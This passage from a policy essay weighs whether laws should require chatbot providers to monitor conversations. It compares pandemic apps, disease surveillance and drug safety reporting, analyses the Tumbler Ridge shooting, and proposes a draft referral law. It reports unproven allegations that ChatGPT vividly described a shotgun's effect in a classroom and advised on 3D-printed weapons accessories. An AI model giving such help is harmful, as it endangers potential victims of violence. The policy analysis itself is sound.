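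These failures alone do not condemn the law, because all four questions are about design, where Morley and colleagues expected trade-offs. The comparison with pandemic apps is still useful, since some of those apps were compulsory too. India required Aarogya Setu for people in areas where the virus was spreading and for all government and private-sector employees. Basu (2020), in *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, defended this requirement as a legitimate measure during a public health emergency, but that reasoning does little to justify a permanent law.

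Björn Lundgren, who shortened the checklist in another chapter of the Macnish and Henschke volume, offers a rule that does not depend on declaring an emergency. Under this rule, an authority may override consent if the app is otherwise acceptable and people would be no freer under the permissible alternative without it. In an outbreak of a disease like Ebola, that alternative might be quarantine.

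The rule partly justifies compulsory AI monitoring. If a government could justifiably ban a model because it helps people build biological weapons, users are freer with a monitored model than with no model. This defense fails when a ban would be unjustified, as it would be for a chatbot whose main fault is flattery. Threatening the ban anyway doesn't justify monitoring, since almost any intrusion looks mild compared with a harsh enough threat.

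Lundgren also dropped the user's right to erase data at will, because contact tracing works less well if users delete parts of the record. Lundgren instead requires the operator to delete data once they no longer serve the purpose. This rule suits misuse monitoring better than the original question does, since a person planning a fraud would have the most reason to erase the record.

The comparison has a gap on the question of compliance. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Kira Vrist Rønn, also in Macnish and Henschke's book, point out that writers on surveillance usually assume a hostile relationship between watcher and watched, which a pandemic lacks. Someone who has caught a virus has done nothing wrong and mainly needs a test and support, but someone a detector flags as a criminal needs the presumption of innocence, notice of the accusation and a way to appeal. These protections come from criminal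 law, and a law on misuse monitoring would have to add them to the checklist. Monitoring for faults involves no suspects, so the health comparison fits it better.

Compulsion makes the first four questions more important. People can delete a voluntary app if they doubt it, but under compulsory monitoring they depend on the legislature having asked whether the monitoring works and whether a less intrusive measure would be enough.

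### Braun and Hummel's criticism

Suppose a university wants to scan students' chats with its tutoring software for signs of suicide risk. An assessor who starts from individual freedom will ask whether the students agreed to the scan, while one who starts from solidarity will ask how many at-risk students it would reach. Even if they accept the same facts about the detector, they may disagree about whether the scan is proportionate.

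Braun and Hummel had such disagreements in mind when they objected that reducing an app's ethics to a few criteria risks avoiding the debate about how to assess them. They wanted a framework that defines the principles precisely and helps people weigh them when they conflict.

The four principles do not supply the values, but the test can still narrow the dispute. If the university's detector misses nine out of ten students at risk, the assessor who cares most about solidarity also has a strong reason to reject it. The two assessors would have to argue about values only if the detector worked.

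Braun and Hummel also objected to the warning by Morley and colleagues that governments might get only one chance. They saw introducing an app as "a learning process, not a one-shot game" and thought the warning could create a false sense of certainty. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Morley and colleagues were worried about losing public trust and also wanted an independent body to repeat the questions regularly. Norway did get a second chance, releasing a less intrusive app in the same year as its first.

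AI companies can learn even faster, as Anthropic did when it announced an alternative to its 30-day rule within three months. But trial and error suits detectors better than stored records, because a company can quickly correct a bad detector but can't take back a leaked conversation.

*COVID-19 and Contact Tracing Apps* (Lucivero, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020) described the apps as a social experiment on a global scale. If a monitoring rule is also an experiment, its subjects are the people who use the monitored AI system, and most of them never volunteered. The people running the experiment should at least tell users what it is meant to discover and what result would end it.

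Circumstances can also change after an assessor has finished the checklist. Lundgren worried that a measure might change what people consider normal, that a less democratic government might inherit it, or that a repressive government elsewhere might cite it as an excuse. These dangers increase with time, so they are greater for a permanent law than for an app that lasts three years. Lundgren proposes building in the protections that the worst political context would require.

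A repressive government could pass its own surveillance law to monitor future conversations, but it could not read those that companies had deleted years earlier. Planning for the worst government is therefore most useful when a legislature decides how much to store and for how long.

### Rare catastrophes and the precautionary principle

Demanding evidence that monitoring prevents biological attacks can seem irresponsible, because thousands of people may die in one while a legislature waits for proof.

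Parker and colleagues faced a similar problem in April 2020, when the world had recorded more than 120,000 deaths from COVID-19 and nobody yet knew how well tracing apps would work. Relying on models, they argued there was a case for regarding such an app as obligatory where feasible, provided it was part of a wider public health response.

Parker and colleagues wrote that an emergency "does not in itself legitimise any intrusion" on privacy or autonomy. They said supporters of the app had to show that the loss of privacy was necessary or much more effective than the alternatives. Supporters also had to minimize that loss, secure the data, be open about how they used them, protect people against discrimination, and explain how far the intrusion would go and how long it would last. Parker and colleagues accepted a likely benefit in place of a proven one, but kept requirements similar to the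 other three principles.

Their argument is weaker for most AI monitoring because they compared the app with lockdown. About a third of the world's population was living under lockdown, and the app might have let many people out sooner, so it could increase freedom even if it reduced privacy. Most chatbot users are under no such restriction, so monitoring them doesn't restore any freedom.

The precautionary principle is a more general argument for acting early. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage is enough reason to take cost-effective measures, even without full scientific certainty. By the same reasoning, a legislature can act on AI before anybody has used a chatbot to build a weapon.

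But this argument is a better reason to act under uncertainty about the danger than under uncertainty about the remedy, because a measure that does not work cannot be cost-effective. Suppose an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attempted each year. On average, monitoring that stops one attempt in five would save two lives a year (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2), while monitoring that stops one in 500 would save one life every 50 years. The danger is the same in both cases, so a legislature needs evidence about the monitoring itself to know which of the two it is paying for.

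The precautionary principle also applies to the monitoring itself. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. An archive of millions of private conversations could do serious and irreversible damage if someone stole it or a repressive government took it over.

The European Commission set out a more workable version of the precautionary principle in guidance issued in 2000. It wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as new evidence came in. Authorities could also decide who had to produce that evidence. A legislature following this guidance could require detectors for the most dangerous requests before anyone had proved their value, as long as it kept the duty narrow and made companies test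 the detectors with planted cases. It would have much less reason to order companies to retain every conversation, because that intrusion is larger and the evidence is no better.

### People who adapt to monitoring

Someone who misuses an AI system may change their behavior once they know about the monitoring, whereas a virus can evolve but can't learn about a tracing app. Macnish and Henschke make a similar point in their introduction, where they warn against treating a pandemic like a war because people, unlike viruses, have intentions and respond to rumor and intelligence.

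Contact-tracing apps and AI monitoring both depend on how people behave. Morley and colleagues worried that some app users would not report that they were ill. But few people who ignored an app were trying to defeat it, whereas some people who misuse AI have a strong reason to avoid detection.

Evidence about a misuse detector goes out of date. A detector that catches 95% of dangerous conversations in its first month may catch far fewer a year later, even if nobody has changed the software. Its operator has to keep testing it on new cases for as long as it runs.

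Adaptation can also make monitoring less proportionate, if the people it is meant to catch leave and everyone else stays. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, the detector produced 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations move elsewhere, only 19 true alerts remain and the number of false ones hardly changes, so there are more than 500 false alerts for each true one. Some of the people who left may have given up their plans, which would be a success, but it would not appear in the alert counts. Detecting it would require measuring the harm itself across services.

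Transparency is also harder for a misuse detector, which may work less well if everyone knows exactly what triggers it. Morley and colleagues gave the better rating to an app whose code anyone could inspect, but Lundgren treated open code as a means to an end and thought it enough that somebody can verify what the software does. An independent inspector could examine the detector in confidence, while the company published the detector's error rates, who can read flagged conversations and when it deletes them. Users need those facts to judge the monitoring, and publishing them gives an attacker little help.

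### Routine disease surveillance

Health agencies were collecting data on disease long before the pandemic, and most of this work has no end date. In 2017, the World Health Organization issued 17 guidelines for it, the first international framework of its kind. The guidelines define surveillance as the continuous, systematic collection and use of health data, which includes data on cancer, injuries and workplace hazards as well as outbreaks (WHO, 2017).

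The four principles address when surveillance is permissible, so a company that never looked for harm would have nothing to justify. Under the WHO guidelines, by contrast, governments have a duty to carry out surveillance, because they cannot protect people from dangers they do not know about. Illnesses caused by dust or lead, for example, often go uncounted in both rich and poor countries.

Once governments have the data, they also have a moral duty to use them to improve health. If AI companies had an equivalent duty, a company that found its chatbot encouraging eating disorders would have to correct it. Under the four principles, monitoring that leads to no action fails on validity, but the company could remedy that by ending the monitoring instead of fixing the chatbot.

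WHO also wants governments to share the burdens of surveillance fairly. They should look for possible harm before and during surveillance and reduce any they find, with special care for people who are already vulnerable. Compensation is sometimes appropriate. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Taiwan gave people in quarantine the equivalent of $147.

Morley and colleagues asked whether everyone could get and use the app, but not who would suffer from its mistakes. Mistakes in AI monitoring may fall mainly on a few groups. A detector might repeatedly flag nurses who ask about overdoses, or people who write in a dialect that was rare in its training data. The false-positive rate could be 0.1% overall but 5% for one of these groups. An operator following WHO's approach would measure each group's rate separately and might compensate a freelancer who lost a week's work to a wrongful suspension.

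WHO is much less demanding about consent than Morley and colleagues. It holds that people are obliged to contribute when proper protections are in place and surveillance needs complete data, because everyone is likely to benefit. This could support a duty to let a public body study how often chatbots harm their users. The argument is weak for a company that also uses the data to improve a product it sells, because much of that benefit goes to the company.

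The guidelines are also a poor fit for monitoring that aims to catch offenders. WHO would not normally let health agencies share identifiable data with bodies likely to act against the people concerned, and would usually require due process before the police could see it. Health workers depend on patients' honesty, and patients who fear the police may stay away.

The WHO guidelines are a less definite test than the four principles. They require benefits in proportion to the risk of harm and openness about how long surveillance will last, but they set no end date and do not consistently require the least intrusive method. They call for continuous independent oversight but do not specify who should provide it. They also do not settle whether private companies must share what they know with the authorities, a serious omission for AI because companies hold most of the evidence.

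### Safety reporting for medicines and medical devices

The rules on medicines fill that gap by putting duties on the maker. Britain began collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Clinical trials involve too few people to reveal every rare reaction, so regulators monitor a medicine for as long as it is on sale.

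In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its medicine must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths linked to a device, so the FDA does not depend only on the maker.

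Regulators then look for patterns, often by comparing the share of reports about one medicine that mention a reaction with the share for all other medicines. If 50 of 1,000 reports about a medicine mention liver failure (5%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other medicines (1%), the ratio is 5. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the medicine caused the reaction, because doctors may have reported more cases after reading about the problem in the news. If the investigation confirms the danger, the maker may have to add a warning or withdraw the product.

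This system intrudes on relatively few people, because it collects details about patients who may have suffered harm rather than everyone who takes the medicine. Makers use a code in place of the patient's name. A similar system for chatbots could collect reports from users, families and doctors without storing ordinary conversations. Parts of it already exist. California sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, as the FDA does for medicines, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets the same general limit for serious incidents with high-risk systems.

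The main weakness is that most harm goes unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of side effects. Reports are especially poor at revealing a rise in a common problem. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a clinical trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Similarly, few people would blame a chatbot if a friend grew lonelier.

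The FDA now also searches the records of insurers and health systems through a network called Sentinel. These organizations keep the records, run the FDA's queries on them and return mostly summary results. This lets the FDA find some harms that nobody reported, without putting every patient's file in one government database. AI companies could similarly answer a regulator's questions about chatbot use, though the regulator would need a way to check their answers.

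Neither reports nor summaries deal well with deliberate misuse. A patient with a rash wants the doctor to know about it, but a thief who uses an AI system to break into a company wants to hide it. The victim may report the break-in without knowing that AI was involved. Looking at what users do may be the only way to detect this kind of harm in time.

| | Four-principle test | WHO guidelines | Medicine and device reporting |
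|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty to monitor? | Nobody | Governments | Makers, and hospitals for some device harms |
| Is there a duty to act on the findings? | No | Yes | Yes, for example through warnings or recalls |
| Is there a rule on sharing burdens fairly? | Only on access to the app | Yes | No general rule |
| Does it require the least intrusive method? | Yes | Only in part | No, though reports leave out patients' names |
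| Does it require an end date? | Yes | No | No |

The two older models show that monitoring can be permanent and still have rules, but neither would stop a company from collecting far more data than it needs. The four principles are better at preventing that, but they don't establish who must look for harm and who must correct it. A legislature could combine the models and the principles by permanently requiring chatbot companies to report and correct serious harm, as drug makers must. It would then apply the four principles whenever a regulator or a company wanted to go beyond those reports and read what users had written.

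## All four tests on one case: scanning chatbot conversations for threats

Suppose a legislature requires every chatbot provider to scan its users' conversations for threats of violence and report any threats to the police. Canada's parliament is considering a milder bill, but this stronger law has obvious appeal after what happened in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

### Tumbler Ridge

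On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without notifying the police.

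OpenAI described what happened in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company banned the account and did nothing more. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, which described gun violence scenarios. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) adds that staff debated a referral before the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI's stated reason was that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police showed up unannounced at their door.

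The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

Later reports raised questions about the chatbot's own replies. One allegation is that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). Another is that it advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). Both allegations remain unproven. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge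 shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

### Strasbourg and Florida

An armed police call-out in Strasbourg shows what can happen when a chatbot conversation reaches the police. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the FBI used Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal online content, to alert the French authorities to a man's exchange with ChatGPT. Police arrested him and searched his home but found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised against his will after his release from custody.

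The public record does not establish how the FBI learned of the exchange. Particle News credits the bureau with detecting it, but also mentions OpenAI's policy of referring rare cases of serious and imminent danger. A referral from OpenAI seems more likely, since the FBI does not normally see people's chats.

The alert was a false positive if its purpose was to find someone about to commit a crime. It may still have correctly identified a man who needed care, but a doctor could have assessed him without an armed search of his home.

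In another case, a referral seems to have worked. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's system detected them, the company told the FBI, and the police arrested him. According to the OECD's AI-written summary, this plausibly prevented harm. But the man had identified his intended victim and described his plan, so his messages would probably have met even a strict threshold for referral. The case is therefore evidence for referring clear threats, but not for referring vaguer ones that are harder to judge.

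### What OpenAI and governments changed

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. Reviewers who saw a potential risk of imminent violence could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its detectors' sensitivity.

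OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) also describes milder responses. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but the parents cannot read the conversations. The company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

In June, the Canadian government introduced House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which covers social media and large chatbots. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and deal with threats in five ways:

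- It does not require providers to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations may make them block uploads of child sexual abuse material.
- The commission must issue guidelines on when a provider should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
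- Each provider must publish any criteria it uses for notifying the police, and generally how many times it has done so.
- Within three years of the law taking effect, the responsible minister must begin a review and then recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

As of December 5, a parliamentary committee had one day of public hearings left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

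The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell the authorities about threats to life that they come across, although it is less clear whether this covers private conversations with a chatbot. Owen and Hayes note that California requires crisis referrals for minors who use companion chatbots, and that Texas prohibits AI systems that encourage violence or self-harm. None of these rules requires a provider to scan every conversation for threats against other people.

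### Validity: detection worked, but the referral did not happen

OpenAI's system flagged the account about eight months before the attack, so detection worked in time. The process failed when the company decided not to refer the account. A law that made OpenAI scan conversations would have required something it was already doing.

A duty to refer might have changed the outcome, but only if the police could have done something useful with the information. Nobody knows what they would have found in June 2025, or whether a visit then would have prevented an attack the following February.

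Detection failed later, when the attacker returned with a second account. The remedy is to recognize banned users better, which does not require reading everyone's conversations. If the allegations about ChatGPT's replies are true, OpenAI could also have reduced the danger by training the model to refuse. Owen and Hayes similarly argue that police reports are a last resort and that regulators should pay more attention to a chatbot's design.

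The case for compulsory scanning is stronger where a provider has no detector. Such a company would have missed the June conversations, and a user banned from ChatGPT could move to its service. To estimate what a scanning law would add, legislators would need to know how many large providers have no detector.

They would also need figures on referrals. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* found that providers' criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 126,597 reports to the US child-protection tipline in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. But it gives no count of the people OpenAI itself referred to the police for threatening violence. The number of emergency requests is not a substitute, because authorities initiate those requests, whereas the company initiates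 referrals.

OpenAI's June 2025 decision is hard to judge without these figures. The reviewers' mistake looks obvious now because everyone knows what the user later did. If only ten accounts had looked equally alarming that year, the company could easily have referred them all, but the decision was much harder if there were 10,000 and nearly all belonged to novelists, angry teenagers or people with intrusive thoughts. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who would never hurt anyone.

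In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could provide some of the missing evidence if an independent body used it to test the criteria, by checking how many of the flagged users later committed serious violence and publishing only the totals.

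Suppose OpenAI had banned 400 Canadian accounts for violent content, and three of those users later attacked someone. If the old criteria would have led to five referrals, including one attacker, and the new criteria to 60, including two, the looser standard would identify one more attacker but also refer 54 more people who attacked nobody. The comparison would be imperfect, since a ban or a police visit may itself change what someone does, but it would be much better evidence than one terrible case.

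Bill C-34 would not produce this evidence. The minister's report must analyze how effectively providers' measures get threatening content reported to the police, but it need not cover how often those reports were right or whether they prevented violence. A company could do well on that measure even if it also reported many harmless users, such as people writing crime fiction.

### Necessity: disclosure rules, a clearer threshold and help for the user

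The mildest alternative is to leave the law as it is. Van Dort explains that US law lets a provider disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canadian privacy law also allows emergency disclosure, but neither country requires it. If OpenAI had judged the danger to be an emergency, it could therefore have told the police in June 2025.

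Permission alone leaves each company to set its own threshold. Two providers could see the same conversation and make opposite decisions, and their users could not find out why. After Tumbler Ridge, companies also have a strong reason to refer too many people to the police, because the public will hear about a missed attacker but probably not about a needless police visit.

A clearer threshold would address this problem without requiring scanning. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that companies should disclose their standards for contacting the police and publish yearly totals, and that the government should develop uniform standards if the companies' own proved too strict. Geist opposed lowering the bar for police reports or making companies monitor what users say, because this would encourage corporate surveillance and could expose people to unwarranted police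 investigations.

Owen and Hayes wanted more regulation than Geist did. They argued that chatbots belong under an online-harms law, with compulsory risk assessments and an independent regulator that can punish companies. They wrote that with such a regulator, Canada would already have known OpenAI's thresholds and would not have had to learn about its failures from a newspaper. But they also doubted that making companies monitor and report private conversations was the answer, which in their view "sits uneasily" with the privacy protections in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. So neither side supports the scanning law, and they disagree mainly about how much power a regulator should have over a chatbot's design.

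Van Dort would go further and make reporting compulsory. Providers would have to send a central tipline the content that their algorithms flagged as a serious threat, and experts there would decide whether to involve the police. The proposal follows the American law on child abuse material, which requires providers to report such material but not to search for it. Independent experts would be better at the kind of decision that went wrong in June 2025, and they would not share a company's interest in avoiding blame.

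But the child-abuse model does not transfer easily to threats. An abuse image is usually illegal whatever the sender intended, and software can recognize known copies, but whether a violent sentence is a threat depends on who wrote it and why. If companies forwarded every automated flag, the tipline would receive thousands of harmless conversations that nobody had checked, along with the users' identities. A less intrusive version would have company reviewers dismiss the clear false positives and send the experts only the remaining cases, withholding users' names until the experts decided to act.

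Any of these versions needs a well-chosen threshold. Bill C-34's guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In Canadian law, reasonable grounds to suspect something require only a reasonable possibility that it is true, so the guidelines could cover many angry conversations. OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk is much narrower. An American company that followed the Canadian wording might also disclose conversations that the US emergency exception does not clearly cover, because a possible risk is not always an emergency.

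Geist also warned that reporting duties would logically extend to emails, texts and everything else people write through an online service. Bill C-34 partly avoids this by excluding private messages on social media, but it has no such exclusion for chatbots. The difference is partly defensible because a chatbot company supplies half of the conversation, so it has more responsibility for it than a company that only delivers messages. But that is a better reason to regulate the chatbot's replies than to report the user's words.

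Offering help to the user is less intrusive than a referral, and a chatbot can do it while the person is still typing. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objected to the crisis provision, arguing that a system cannot find every prohibited conversation without scrutinizing many lawful ones. It warned that this would discourage people from asking about terrorism or mental health, for example.

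Although the bill says it does not require searches, the chatbot must recognize a dangerous statement before it can respond to one. But the model already processes every message to produce an answer, and a check that only changes the answer shows the conversation to nobody else. The additional intrusion begins when the provider stores an alert or passes it to a person. The provision requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, which leaves the user to decide whether to make contact. Epoch Times misreads it as making companies refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP.

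Someone determined to kill can ignore a crisis line, so a law still needs a way to deal with the few cases in which a reviewer sees a serious danger. A referral threshold combined with immediate help provides one. Compulsory scanning is more intrusive, and nobody has shown that it would prevent more attacks, so it fails the necessity test for now. Legislators would have reason to reconsider it if a trial showed that providers without detectors were missing serious threats.

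### Time limits: a renewal vote and three deletion dates

Bill C-34 requires a review within three years and then every five years. The minister's report is due a year after each review is finished, but the bill does not limit how long a review may take. The only question the report must answer about the strength of the police notification guidelines is whether to make them compulsory. A minister could recommend weakening or abolishing them as part of the general review, but the report does not have to consider either option.

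A compulsory referral law should expire after three years unless parliament renews it. If it expired, voluntary guidelines would replace the duty, so companies could still warn the police about an obvious threat even if parliament were deadlocked.

A deletion rule is harder to set because the warning came about eight months before the attack. If OpenAI had deleted everything about the account after 30 days, it could not have connected the attacker's two accounts, and investigators would have lost the conversations that led to the ban. But keeping every flagged conversation for years would create an archive of violent fantasies, jokes and fears, most of them from people who did nothing wrong.

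Bill C-34 has a reasonable compromise for social media. A company that removes content that incites violence must preserve that content and the related data for a year. It must then destroy them as soon as feasible, unless a court order or similar demand requires it to keep them or it would normally keep the data. The bill has no equivalent rule for chatbots. A chatbot provider must keep the records that show its compliance, for a period the commission would set later.

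A chatbot law could set different retention periods depending on what the reviewers decided. Conversations they dismissed as harmless could be deleted after 30 days. If they banned the user without telling the police, the company could keep the flagged conversations and account details for a year. That would have covered the eight months in this case, but a single attack is a weak basis for choosing a number. A trial of the scanning could show how long before violence such warnings usually appear.

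If the company refers someone, the police should also delete their copy of the record after a year unless an investigation or court case is still open. Otherwise the man in Strasbourg could remain in a police database as a suspected attacker long after prosecutors had dropped his case. He should be able to obtain the record before it is deleted, because he may need it to challenge what happened.

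### Proportionality: lives saved, police visits and people who stop asking

The possible benefit is very large. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge and another 27 were injured. If a referral law prevented even one such attack, many people would accept a good deal of inconvenience and some loss of privacy.

The harm a referral does depends on how the police respond. A phone call or a visit by a plain-clothes officer and a mental health nurse can be unpleasant, but an armed search can terrify a family and may end in violence. Most referrals will concern people who would never have attacked anyone, so a law that controls only what companies send to the police would leave much of this harm uncontrolled.

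Suppose a country's law leads to 1,000 referrals a year, five of them for people who would otherwise carry out an attack. The police stop two of those people, and each attack would have killed two people, so the law saves four lives a year. If the police send armed officers every time and one visit in 1,000 ends in a death, the visits cause about one death a year, so the law still seems worth having.

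But news of the visits might make people in distress afraid to confide in a chatbot. If 10,000 people stopped doing so, and one in 2,000 of them died because they missed help the chatbot would have led them to, that would add five deaths, and the law would cause six in total while preventing four. If the figure were one in 20,000, the law would cause about one and a half deaths in total, fewer than it prevented. Nobody has measured this effect, so a government cannot honestly present either result as fact.

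Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers might refer threats to the police. Their anger is some evidence that people care about such referrals, but it does not show how many changed what they typed. Users who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them are the kind who might keep quiet, and they could benefit from being pointed to a therapist.

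These estimates also overstate the benefit of compulsory scanning if they count attacks that voluntary monitoring would have caught. OpenAI found both the Florida man and the Tumbler Ridge attacker without any duty to scan. The benefit of a scanning law is limited to the additional attacks it would prevent, while the law would extend the intrusion to every user of every service it covers.

A Canadian scanning law would also face a demanding legal standard. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on how the bill affects Charter rights, says that a law authorizing a search must strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and that the search may intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. An order to search everyone's conversations, most of which have nothing to do with violence, would be much harder to defend under this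 standard than guidelines for handling a threat that a company has already found.

People who are wrongly reported also need a way to object. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but an appeal to the company cannot undo a police visit. Bill C-34 gives chatbot users no right to learn that a provider reported them. There are good reasons to keep a report secret while the police are trying to prevent an attack, but few to keep it from an innocent person once the case is closed.

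### Meta's private mode

On May 13, 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes users' chatbot conversations in sealed hardware, so Meta cannot read them. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes it as the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design rather than promised. Meta cannot easily refer these conversations to the police, hand them to a litigant or lose them in a data breach.

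The same protection covers someone planning an attack. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used a service like this, no reviewer would have seen her conversations and the company could not have banned her for them. Her victims' families might also have been unable to find out what the chatbot told her. Supporters of private modes should admit this loss of safety.

A law that required scanning would have to prohibit the mode or force Meta to put a detector inside the sealed hardware. The detector could send out only a category and a severity score, as OpenAI's system for business customers does. But police who received only "violence, high severity" could hardly tell whether the user was writing a novel or planning a massacre. For the alert to be useful, the detector would have to send the conversation too. Users would then have to trust that nobody would later extend the list of reportable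 subjects from murder to drugs or political protest.

Prohibiting the private mode would not stop careful attackers either, since they can run a freely available model on their own computers. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker was less careful, and used ChatGPT under a second account even though OpenAI had banned her first. This suggests that it matters whether a private mode is optional or the default. If it is optional, some dangerous users will probably stay on the ordinary service, where the company can notice them, whereas a default private mode would hide everyone's conversations from the company.

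Some protection is possible even when the company cannot see any conversations. The model still processes the user's words, so it can refuse to help with a weapon, interrupt the conversation and offer a crisis line, as Bill C-34 would require. Regulators can test the model with their own questions. Friends and relatives can report someone who frightens them, and a user can choose to share a conversation.

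On present evidence, a ban on private modes would be disproportionate, because every user would lose the protection and nobody knows how many attacks the ban would prevent. In return for allowing private modes, a government could reasonably require each provider to show an independent tester, before launch, that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests at least as reliably in private mode as in ordinary mode. The test is needed because no reviewer will be there to catch the model's mistakes after launch.

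### The verdict and a draft requirement

A court that applied the principles in order would stop at the first, because the argument for the scanning law relies on an attack in which scanning had already worked. The verdicts on the other principles are useful for drafting something better.

| Principle | Scan every conversation and report threats | Report serious threats already found, with no duty to scan |
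|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | Fails: nobody has shown that it would prevent more attacks than present monitoring | Unproven, but it addresses the decision that failed, and a trial could test it |
| Necessity | Fails: a clearer threshold and help for users are milder and remain untested | Passes if voluntary guidelines turn out to be too weak |
| Time limit | Fails unless the law sets an expiry date and deletion periods | Passes with the same additions |
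| Proportionality | Fails: it exposes every user for an unknown additional benefit | Could pass if the police respond with restraint and few referrals are mistaken |

A requirement that could pass all four tests might read as follows:

1. A provider must notify the national police within 24 hours if a trained reviewer has reasonable grounds to suspect that a user will kill or seriously injure another person. The user need not have named a target, a method or a time.
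2. Nothing in this law requires a provider to search conversations, or to design a service so that it can read them.
3. The notice may contain only what the police need to find the user and understand the threat.
4. The police may use the notice only to prevent or prosecute serious violence. Unless they reasonably believe that an attack is imminent, they must make first contact without a show of force and together with a crisis worker.
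5. The provider must delete conversations that its reviewers dismissed after 30 days, and records of users it banned but did not report after one year. The police must delete a notice after one year. A record may be kept longer only for an open investigation, court case or complaint.
6. Once the police close a case, they must tell the person about the notice within 90 days and explain how to obtain and challenge it. Only a court may extend that period.
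7. Every six months, providers must publish how many conversations they flagged, reviewed and reported. The police must give the outcome of each notice to an independent body, which must publish the totals.
8. Clause 1 is voluntary guidance for the first year. It becomes binding only if the independent body finds that at least one in five notices concerned a serious danger, and that the notices helped to prevent violence. It expires three years later unless parliament renews it.

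The first clause keeps Bill C-34's standard of reasonable suspicion but drops the words "a risk", so a reviewer must suspect an attack, not just the possibility of one. The one-in-five figure is a judgment about how many mistaken visits are acceptable, and a legislature might choose a lower figure if first contact is usually a phone call. OpenAI's conversations with the Tumbler Ridge attacker would be the obvious first test of the wording, and an independent body should be able to read them before parliament makes the duty binding.
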